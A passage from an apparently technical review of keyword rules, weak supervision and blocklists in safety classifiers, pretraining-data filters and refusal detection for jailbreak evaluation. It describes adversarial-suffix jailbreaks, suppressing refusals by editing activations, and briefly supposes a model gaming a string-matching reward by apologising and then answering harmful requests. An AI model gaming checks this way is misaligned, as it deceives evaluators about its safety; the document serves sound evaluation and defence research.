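$$\tilde p(x)=(1-\eta)\,p(x)+\eta\,(1-p(x)),$$

and therefore

$$\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)\left(p(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

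As long as the flip rate $\eta$ is below 50%, the two sides have the same sign, so the best decision for every text stays the same. With 30% of labels flipped, a text that is harmful with probability 0.9 still gets the label "harmful" 66% of the time. The noise weakens the pattern, but enough data will still reveal it.

Lang and colleagues point out that a rule's errors, by contrast, are deterministic, because the rule gives a text the same label every time, whether right or wrong. If a rule mislabels a whole region of texts, such as all threats without a listed word, then $\tilde p(x)=1-p(x)$ throughout that region. The decision that best fits the labels there is the wrong one, and more data of the same kind only makes the classifier more confident in it.

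Labels can contain such errors even when their average accuracy is high. The keyword filter described earlier matched 20,000 of a million posts and missed 6,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. If a team labels all 980,000 unmatched posts harmless, 99.4% of those labels are correct. But the wrong labels all fall on the harmful posts that the keywords missed, which would do far more damage than flipping 0.6% of the labels at random.

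*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) measured how randomly flipped training labels affect LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters. LeanGuard is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and outputs labels directly. Na trained it on 127,465 labelled examples, then repeated the training with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped independently, and did the same with T5, an older model with 220 million parameters. Na scored both models by their average F1 over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

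| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |
| Average change per 10% flipped | −0.81 | −1.55 |

LeanGuard trained with 10% of its labels flipped still matched GuardReasoner-1B, which had trained on the original labels. GuardReasoner-1B is a guard model three times LeanGuard's size that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The result is reassuring about occasional annotator mistakes. T5's performance fell almost twice as much as LeanGuard's, but the two models differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show why LeanGuard was more robust.

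The experiment is weak evidence about seed rules, because labels were flipped equally often in every kind of text. Each mislabelled threat still had many similar, correctly labelled threats in the training set, whereas a rule would have mislabelled those too. To test robustness to rule errors, one could relabel as harmless every threat that contains no word on the rule's list, retrain the model and measure its recall on such threats. That recall could fall sharply even if well under 10% of the labels were wrong. The corpus may also have contained systematic errors from the start, which would then be present even in the 0% row.

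### How a classifier can beat its rules

Classifiers sometimes outperform the rules that trained them, but the 2016 theory from Ratner and colleagues doesn't explain why. They proved that, with a fixed set of labelling functions, error falls as fast with more unlabelled examples as it normally does with more labelled ones. The proof assumes that once the functions' votes are known, the text holds no further information about the true label. Lang and colleagues note that under this assumption, training a classifier would bring no gain.

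Their own theory covers two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the classifier gets items right that the rules labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on items the rules left unlabelled. Both are forms of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model (the student) learns from a less capable source of labels (the teacher, here a set of rules) and surpasses it.

Both effects depend on the classifier treating similar texts alike. For example, one rule might wrongly label "how do I kill a Python process" harmful because it contains "kill", while another correctly labels "how do I stop a Python process" harmless because it mentions programming. A classifier that treats paraphrases alike can't fit both labels. If most of the paraphrases have correct labels, it fits the data best by giving them all the correct label. For the same reason, it can classify an unlabelled text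 correctly if most of the similar labelled texts have correct labels.

Lang and colleagues state this as two conditions. The classifier must be robust, meaning that it usually gives a text and its neighbours the same label. Neighbours can be any texts that count as similar, such as fluent paraphrases. The data must also have a property called expansion, which links the rules' mistakes to their correct labels. Take the texts of one class that the rules label, and divide them into a set $G$ with correct labels and a set $B$ with wrong ones. Expansion with constants $c$ and $q$ requires that

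$$P(\mathcal N(U)\mid B)>c\,P(U\mid G)$$

for every relevant subset $U$ of $G$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of it, where $\mathcal N(U)$ is the set of neighbours of $U$. In words, any sizeable group of correctly labelled texts must have neighbours among a good share of the mislabelled ones. The relevant subsets are those that the student's possible mistakes can pick out, which is why the choice of student matters.

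Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels in the class, which must be below one half. If the student is perfectly robust and fits the labels well enough, then

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement with the labels}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right).$$

The worst case is $c=0$, where the student's departures from the labels add to the labels' own errors. When $c$ exceeds two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student must be closer to the truth than to its training labels.

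They tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude rule. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", labelled it negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and abstained otherwise. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors reflecting the text's meaning. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

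| True class | Rule's error where it voted | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the rule abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but inherited those on positive ones. The measured values of $c$ were 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. With these values, the formula gives a maximum error of about 9% for negative reviews, below the rule's 11%, and 37% for positive reviews, above the rule's 33%. The theory therefore correctly predicted in which class the student would correct the rule's errors. In both classes, the student also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word.

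A student model that only counts words might learn nothing beyond the rule. It can reproduce every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which would leave it no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

This was a single small experiment, and measuring $c$ required true labels and machine-written paraphrases, so a team with only rules couldn't run the check. It does suggest that a safety classifier can correct a rule's mistakes when they are scattered among correctly labelled paraphrases. But if a rule mislabels an entire dialect, or every use of a coded insult, the mislabelled examples have no correctly labelled neighbours and the classifier is likely to inherit the mistake.

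### Pretraining, and when to stop

Pretraining puts paraphrases near each other. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) took three versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words, and trained them on labels from rules. When the pretraining corpus was small, the model fitted the rules' labels faster than the true ones and struggled to outperform the rules at any point. Early in training on the rules' labels, the version with the most pretraining predicted the true labels better than the rules' labels, even though it had not been trained on the true ones. As training continued, it increasingly reproduced the rules' mistakes.

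The inductive bias from pretraining therefore helps only for a while. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the student should avoid excessive training on weak labels, and that the teacher must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence. A keyword rule that treats every match as certain harm is not well calibrated.

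A more capable student isn't automatically safer. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a linear student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have the same average squared error in two situations, but the student's error is 6 in one and 3 in the other, because in the first it can represent the teachers' largest error. Almost any text classifier can represent "contains this word", so limited capacity is unlikely to filter out a keyword rule's errors. To avoid them, the classifier has to favor other patterns.

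So the most accurate rule needn't train the best classifier. *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a possible example. Its three labelling functions for tweets had similar F1 scores, between 0.845 and 0.888, on the roughly 40% of tweets that each could label. Yet one produced the worst classifier in all three network designs. The paper suggests that its keywords may have generalised poorly.

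A mismatch between the teacher's training data and the student's can also prevent the student from surpassing the teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers trained on data with a misleading pattern that a minority group breaks. For example, most camels in the data might stand in deserts and a few in pastures. With enough teacher-labelled data, the student always improved on the teacher if the minority's share was the same in both datasets, but if the shares differed, it could fail to improve even with unlimited data.

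Their teacher is a trained model, so the result applies most directly when a team trains a first classifier on a keyword sample and uses it to label ordinary traffic. Few of the harmful items in the keyword sample lack a keyword, but many of those in the traffic do. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently helped in their experiments, which included several image benchmarks. This could backfire with keyword rules, because a classifier may be most confident about examples that contain a listed word.

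Other recent work also finds limits that adding more weak labels doesn't remove. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, brief training on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the correct answer as the amount of data grows. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still perform worse than models trained on true ones, and that confidently wrong labels are especially damaging when the data change. It proposes using a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

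### What a few clean labels can do

If a model drifts towards its rules' mistakes, someone has to decide when to stop training. That decision usually requires clean labels, meaning labels that careful annotators have checked. Zhu and colleagues found that published methods of weak supervision had relied on clean labels, often thousands, to make such choices. When they re-ran five methods on eight standard datasets with only rule-made labels to guide these choices, the methods barely outperformed the rules themselves.

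The researchers then trained a model directly on the clean labels, without any rules. On most of the classification datasets, about ten clean examples per class were enough to match or beat one of the best weak supervision methods, which used the same examples only to tune its training. With fewer than five per class, weak supervision still performed better. Training first on the rules' labels and then on the clean ones worked about as well as the most elaborate methods. But with 50 clean examples per class, the rules improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

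This is a serious objection to writing labelling functions, but it is weaker for safety classifiers. The eight datasets covered tasks such as sorting news by topic and judging reviews, where examples of each class are easy to find, and none was about harmful text. Only 0.16% of the random Nigerian tweets were hateful, so finding ten hateful examples would take labelling about 6,250 random tweets. Ten examples would also cover little of the variety in hate speech.

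Finding the clean examples by keyword takes less work but makes them less useful. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean labels that agreed with the rules' labels. Performance fell substantially when more than 70% agreed, and the best share was around half. Even clean sets in which every label contradicted the rules worked well on most datasets. The only contradictions a keyword search can find are harmless posts that contain a listed word, and these don't help the classifier learn to catch harmful posts that contain none.

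Clean labels also supply information that no quantity of unlabelled text can. Li and Cai constructed two situations with identical teacher outputs and unlabelled data. A student trained on a given teacher does better than the teacher in one situation and worse in the other, so no procedure can tell which situation it is in without a true label. They also show that the number of clean labels needed to choose between teachers depends on how many questions about the teachers remain open, not on the size of the student's representation, so a small set can be enough. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend some of it on texts where all the rules abstain, as the moderators at bol.com did when they revised their rules.

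### Machine-written functions and word scores in the loss

Language models can now write the labelling functions. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, observe that these functions are often shallow, relying on words or local patterns. Asked for a rule to detect positive reviews, a model might well suggest searching for "excellent", as a person would. Generated functions take less human effort than hand-written ones but may have much the same blind spots.

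EXPONA combines three types of labelling function. A language model writes keyword rules from a description of the task. Small classifiers, trained on a few labelled examples, assign labels using word frequencies and abstain when their confidence is low. Other functions use a pretrained model to compare texts by meaning. EXPONA then discards functions that seem inaccurate or redundant. On eleven text classification datasets, it labelled 98.9% of items on average, while earlier automatic methods labelled between 78.6% and 95.1%. Classifiers trained on its labels scored 3–46% higher in weighted F1.

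The higher coverage is useful because a classifier can't learn much about text that its training set leaves out. But votes on nearly every item can still be wrong, and average F1 doesn't show whether the remaining errors cluster in one kind of text. EXPONA also needs some labelled examples from the start. Two of its three types of function are small classifiers, so its success is partly evidence for going beyond keyword rules.

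A word rule can also enter training without assigning any labels. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a guard model called LEG that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible. Its training data include labels for individual words, which GPT-4o-mini supplied. For each word, they count how often it occurs in safe and unsafe contexts in the training data, $c_{\text{safe}}$ and $c_{\text{unsafe}}$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the word's polarity score is

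$$\delta=\frac{|c_{\text{safe}}-c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}}+c_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

if its label in the current prompt matches its more common use, and 0 otherwise. The score then increases the training loss for that word:

$$\text{loss}=\left[1+\delta\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\right]\times\text{ordinary loss},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the extra penalty fades as the model improves. A similar score applies to the prompt as a whole.

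Suppose "kill" is unsafe in 90 training contexts and safe in 10, so its score is 0.8. In "How to kill someone?", the word is unsafe, which matches its more common use. If $\gamma$ is 2, the loss rises by 51% when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2, and by 0.2% when it gives a probability of 0.95. In "How to kill a computer process?", the word is safe, so the score is 0 and the loss doesn't change.

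The word counts therefore never override a label, so this is a gentler use of a word rule than letting it vote on labels. But they do bias training, because an error of the same size is weighted 51% more heavily when the model misses the violent "kill" than when it flags the harmless one. In principle, this could make the model more likely to flag text just because it contains the word.

The ablation gives the method modest support. Islam and Surdeanu compared the full loss with a version that lacked both the polarity scores, which are based on word counts, and the term $(1-p)^\gamma$, which gives extra weight to difficult examples. Across 36 combinations of training data, test data, model size and task, the full loss did better in 22. It did better in 17 of the 24 comparisons on data from a different source than the training set, but in only 5 of the 12 on data from the same source. Many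 of the differences were smaller than one point. Because the simpler version dropped both components at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

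## Blocklists placed in front of a learned filter

A blocklist placed in front of a classifier checks every document and sends only the matches to the classifier. Most documents pass without reaching the classifier, so it cannot correct the list's misses, whereas it can sometimes correct the mistakes of rules that labelled its training data.

In the earlier recall formula, $c$ was the share of harmful text that matches the list, and $R_1$ and $R_0$ were the classifier's recall with and without a match. Here $R_0$ is zero, however good the classifier is, so total recall is

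$$R = cR_1.$$

If the list matches 80% of harmful documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, total recall is 72%. Improving the classifier to 99% raises the total to 79%, and a perfect classifier would reach 80%. The list's false positives matter much less, since the classifier can correct them. A first-stage list should therefore be broad, even if its precision is low.

Developers use this design mainly to save compute when they filter pretraining data.

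### The filter in Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues describe such a filter in unusual detail. They wanted to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Further training easily undoes most safeguards added after pretraining, so they removed the relevant text before pretraining. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, which is biology related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They took this target from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark that comes with 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. Below, "harmful" means containing proxy knowledge.

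A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the blocklist under human instructions. It read 15,231 of the proxy papers and extracted technical terms. Its instructions were to skip common English words and words that the pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus". In a second pass, it judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team then kept only terms for which at least 40% of occurrences in the labelled papers were in proxy papers. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses", "phage library" and "in situ hybridisation".

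That is far more than the moderators at bol.com could write from memory in an hour. But the instructions also asked for terms that are rare or nonexistent outside scientific literature, so a document that explains a dangerous technique in everyday language might not contain any of them.

Documents with at least two listed terms go to the classifier. This rule escalated 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the 89 million documents used for annealing, a shorter final phase of training with more scientific and instructional text.

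The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads long documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. At this threshold, the filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, just over half of those escalated. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2.02%. Lowering the threshold raises $R_1$ but does not affect the roughly 91% of documents that the classifier never reads.

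The pipeline increased total training compute by at most 0.83%, and about half of that went into generating synthetic examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the escalated documents took only about 0.25% of training compute. Without the blocklist, the classifier would have had to process all 550 billion training tokens. The paper assumes about two operations per parameter for each token, and ModernBERT-Large has 395 million parameters, so this would have taken about 1.4% of training compute. By this estimate, the blocklist saved a little over 1%. The saving would be a smaller share for a larger model trained on the same text.

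### What the 98% recall figure measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. The document counts below come from their description of the test data.

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark papers and rewrites | 9,782 | 12,884 | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents | 10,809 | 19,521 | 44.02% | 98.21% |

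The second set cannot show that the blocklist works on ordinary web text, because every web document in it had already matched the list. These documents came from a pool of about 75,000 that the blocklist had escalated and Llama 3.3 had then labelled.

The slight rise in recall, from 98.02% to 98.21%, comes entirely from added harmful documents that the list couldn't miss. The list missed about 194 harmful documents in each set, out of 9,782 in the first and 10,809 in the second, so it caught all 1,027 of the added ones. The precision figures imply about 6,900 false positives in the first set and 13,500 in the second, an increase that matches the 6,637 harmless web documents added.

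The other harmful test documents closely resemble the ones used to write the list. A quarter are papers from the same collection. The rest are versions of those papers that a Llama model rewrote as articles, lectures or exams, and the prompts for articles and lectures included an instruction to keep all technical terminology. The rewrites therefore vary the style but largely preserve the words on the list. The team kept each paper's rewrites in the same split as the paper, so the list was not tested on papers it came from. The 98% result shows that terms from some papers in a collection also match other papers in it. That is useful, since scientific papers are a likely source of this knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how well the list would work on forum posts or news stories.

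The precision figures are also hard to apply to real data, because more than a third of the documents in each test set are harmful, a far higher share than on the web. Of the roughly 75,000 escalated web documents, Llama labelled only 11% harmful, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases as harmful. If those documents are typical, the list's precision on web text is about 11%.

Keywords also influenced the choice of harmless biology papers, because the benchmark's creators had excluded papers that matched unpublished keywords for the topics of their questions. Harmless papers that share vocabulary with dangerous ones are therefore probably under-represented. This makes the list look more precise than it is, and would have made individual terms look more distinctive when the team applied the 40% cut-off. The classifier could also learn to use keywords as a shortcut, but the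 53,051 harmless web documents in its training set counteract this because each contains at least two listed terms.

The list's recall on web text, $c$, is unknown and may not be low. If 11% of the escalated pretraining documents are harmful, the list caught about 3.8 million harmful documents. It passed another 375 million documents without escalating them. $c$ is about 91% if one in a thousand of those is harmful, and about 50% if one in a hundred is. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filters on the actual training data because so much text is hard to label, but labelling a random sample of the passed documents would give an estimate of how many harmful ones the list missed.

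### Comparing one stage with two

A one-stage filter removes every escalated document without running the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on each combination of one-stage and two-stage filtering. They tested proxy knowledge with multiple-choice questions and with cloze questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language ability.

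| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| One stage | One stage | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| One stage | Two stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | One stage | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

All four filters reduced proxy knowledge substantially, and their averages over the two kinds of question differ by only about one percentage point. The classifier could therefore return many escalated documents to the training data without much effect on proxy knowledge. Two-stage filtering appears to preserve general ability slightly better, but most of its advantage over using one-stage filtering throughout training comes from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The paper gives two LAMBADA scores for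 the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%, so this advantage may be noise.

Even with the classifier, the two-stage filter removed some harmless documents, including a story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about making code harder to reverse-engineer. Errors like these are expected at such a low threshold.

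O'Brien and colleagues argue that the low scores on proxy knowledge imply high recall. The results partly support this, especially the near-chance cloze scores. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. The filter clearly removed much of what the benchmark measures. However, the benchmark's creators wrote questions from papers in the same collection that supplied the blocklist, so the questions may favour knowledge that appears alongside the listed terms.

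The comparison also doesn't measure how the blocklist's misses affect the trained model. All four filters applied the blocklist first, so they all kept the harmful documents it missed. Measuring this effect would require training another model on data that the classifier had filtered without a blocklist.

### The C4 word list and its audit

Some earlier filters used a word list with no classifier behind it. The best-known example is the filter for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers made from an April 2019 web snapshot and used to train the language model T5. One cleaning step discarded every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

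Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated the corpus with and without this step. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, but 21% of the text. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, and the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others. A two-term trigger, as in *Deep Ignorance*, probably also selects long documents disproportionately, though less strongly than a one-term trigger would.

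The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what the list had removed. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to filter out mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers also read 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those mentioning "gay".

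The list also removed 42% of documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These rates are rough because they depend on a dialect model trained on tweets. But the differences are large and resemble the biases that keyword sampling produces in hate speech datasets.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text. Their evidence mostly concerns false positives, which a second stage could reduce. A competent classifier reviewing the flagged pages would probably restore a medical article or a debate about same-sex marriage. But it couldn't catch hateful or lewd text that contains no listed word, because the list wouldn't flag it. They mention this problem too, but didn't measure how much such text the list missed.

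A more recent audit by Stranisci and colleagues found both kinds of error. They tested the C4 list on sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. The list matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read, though the sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that the guard model MD-Judge flagged for toxicity or harmful representation. This suggests that the filters missed harmful text, but MD-Judge could be wrong about some of these sentences.

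Lists of websites can be too broad as well. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that commonly used blocklists included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

Word lists work better for some subjects than for others. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that keyword matching can easily remove specific facts or events, but that removing abstract concepts or viewpoints requires a model. Word lists suit virology better than hate speech because experts have names for viruses, proteins and laboratory methods.

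### Pretraining filters without a word list

Some recent filters run a classifier on all the text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a small fine-tuned language model as the classifier. Training on the filtered data reduced a model's accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant drop in useful abilities.

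The team also tried adding a list of dangerous named entities, such as might appear in weapons research. They scored documents by the density of these names to avoid penalising long documents for their length. The list ran in parallel with the classifier, so either could flag a document. At a given classifier threshold, a list used this way can only raise recall, whereas a list in front of the classifier can only lower it. Adding the list didn't consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, so the team left it out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may already have caught much of the harmful text containing those names.

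Another of their results suggests that a filter's test score may not predict how well it works in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, did best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small model. But when the team used it as a second step after the small model, the combined filter did not reduce knowledge about weapons at all. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A blocklist tested mostly on scientific papers and rewrites of them could have the same problem.

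Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, go further and classify individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They do so partly because meaning depends on context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and partly because removing a whole document over a short passage wastes harmless text. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents, with less damage to knowledge of biology. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

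They didn't compare their method with a blocklist followed by a classifier, so we can't attribute the gains to dropping the list. They also still used a hand-set rule to label the classifier's training tokens. The rule relied on features inside another language model that respond to medical text. It labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that also activated one. They chose the cut-offs mostly by inspection. The rule only supplies training labels, and the finished classifier reads every token, so it can disagree with the rule.

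Other teams still use word lists. *MidTool* (2026), which collects technical documentation for training AI agents, puts a broad screen of keywords and web addresses before a lightweight classifier. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the researchers wrote a blocklist by hand to remove stories and discussions of AI turning against people, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled set while removing less than 10% of the training data. Even perfect recall on that set would be weak evidence of recall on other text, because they used the set to design the list and many of its documents came from searches for science fiction terms or from sites about AI safety.

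*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) handles the same problem more carefully. The experiment required text that didn't refer to certain animals, so the researchers screened it with lists that included animal names and associated words, such as "grizzly" and "hibernate" for bears. Because a text can describe an animal without naming it, they also had a language model look for references the screen had missed. They used the model only to check the list, not to remove text.

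It is unclear which approach the largest AI companies prefer. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that these companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the results.

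Dropping the word list removes its limit on recall, but recall is still hard to measure. *DETER* (2026), which also uses a classifier to filter medical text, acknowledges that the same classifier selected some of the evaluation data. Those data may therefore share the filter's blind spots, so the researchers also tested their models on outside text and benchmarks.

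## Refusal phrases: from string matching to learned refusal detection

To test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, researchers send it such requests and search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as compliance. A match therefore counts in the model's favor, whereas a match with a pretraining blocklist counts against a document.

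### The string-matching judge

Andy Zou and colleagues used this rule in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to score an automated jailbreak, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains none of the listed phrases, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows the same procedure and prints its list. The list includes obvious refusal phrases such as "My apologies", but also "Hello!", "OpenAI", "illegal" and "As an". A reply that complies with the request but begins "As an experienced locksmith" would therefore count as a refusal.

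Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, report that most work on detecting refusals still relies on Zou's thirteen prefixes, often unchanged. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used a list of 30 phrases as their main measure for scoring about 215,000 replies from 82 models because it is "deterministic, free, and instantaneous". They compared it with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on a subsample of 38,947 replies because each GPT-4o-mini call costs money.

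A phrase list also has the advantage of giving the same answer every time. When Glass and Miron had a large language model label 4.2 million examples five times, more than half of the examples flagged in any pass did not get the same label in all five.

Phrase lists can also work well where replies are formulaic. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), researchers audited a list they had used on answers to unanswerable questions, with entries such as "cannot" and "no solution". They found four false positives in 4,500 outputs, though they still switched to a language model judge for their headline results. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), however, the original pattern missed refusals with a curly apostrophe because it used a straight one.

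### Refusal wording and harmful content

The string rule tests a reply's wording, but its users usually want to know whether the model gave harmful help. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scored the two separately. They suppressed refusals in 13 chat models by editing the models' internal activity, which could in principle leave a model that never apologises but writes nonsense. A reply got a refusal score of 1 if it contained a listed phrase, and a safety score of 1 if the guard model Llama Guard 2 classified it as safe. Crossing wording with content gives four cases:

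| | Harmful content | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal phrase | An apology followed by the instructions. The string rule counts a refusal, wrongly. | A plain refusal, which the rule counts correctly, or a normal answer that happens to include "I cannot", which it doesn't. |
| Contains no refusal phrase | The instructions alone. The rule counts a successful attack, correctly. | Gibberish, irrelevant advice or an unlisted way of declining. The rule counts a successful attack, wrongly. |

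The errors on harmful and harmless replies push the attack success rate in opposite directions. Let $t$ be the share of replies with harmful content, $m$ the share of those that contain a listed phrase, and $e$ the share of the remaining replies that contain none. The measured rate is

$$t(1-m)+(1-t)e.$$

Suppose 20% of replies are harmful, 10% of the harmful replies include an apology that matches a listed refusal phrase, and 40% of the harmless replies contain no listed phrase. If string matching counts every reply without a listed phrase as harmful, it measures a harmful reply rate of $0.18+0.32=50\%$, two and a half times the true rate.

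Helm and colleagues found a gap of about this size. Their phrase list gave a mean attack success rate of 51.3%, while GPT-4o-mini, asked whether each reply gave substantive help, gave 22.6%. If GPT-4o-mini's labels were correct, the phrase list counted at least 37% of the replies without substantive help as jailbreaks. Both methods are automatic, so the comparison doesn't establish the true rate. But they ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so the phrase list may be adequate for finding the most vulnerable models even if its percentages are badly off.

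*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the bottom right of the table. After the researchers altered a model's internal features, it answered one harmful request by repeating the word "the". When asked how to start an illegal brothel, it gave generic tips for a home-based business. String matching counts both replies as jailbreaks because neither contains an apology. The researchers also found Llama Guard unreliable on such replies, although their paper is inconsistent about whether Llama Guard rates nonsense as too safe or too dangerous. They used the HarmBench classifier instead.

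A list of harmful words can rate a refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a list that matches parts of words, so "harm" also matches "harmless". Models also often name the harm they are refusing to cause. One ordinary refusal scored 30 for harmfulness, while a dangerous answer that avoided the listed terms would score 0. A successful attack could therefore lower the harm score, because the model would no longer be refusing.

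These errors matter more when someone optimises against the rule. Helm and colleagues tested defences that put an example of a refusal before each request, and selected the examples using attack success rates. Choosing the defence from the most similar model, rather than from another model by the same developer, reduced attack success by a further 4.1 percentage points when measured with the phrase list, but by only 0.9 when measured with GPT-4o-mini. Models may have learned from the examples to use listed phrases more than to withhold help. But the success rate measured with GPT-4o-mini was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

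Using the string rule as a training reward would be even riskier, because a model could earn the reward by apologising and then answering. In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call prefix matching brittle and base their model's reward on verdicts from the HarmBench classifier and a second language model. The attacks they defend against tend to produce harmful text only after the first 20 tokens, so a check on the opening words would miss it.

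### Learned judges and their agreement with people

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, replaced string matching with a classifier trained on labels from GPT-4. The classifier reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is an instance of the requested behaviour. Its prompt, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reproduces, still contains hand-written rules. For example, vague or very short replies don't count, and a reply to a coding request must include code. These rules exclude a reply such as "the the the" without listing any phrases, but a model has to interpret them.

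StrongREJECT, another benchmark from 2024, targets what its title calls "empty jailbreaks", in which a model stops refusing but gives nothing useful. Its scorer rates how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether it refuses. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, separately classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. It was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset with labels for all three.

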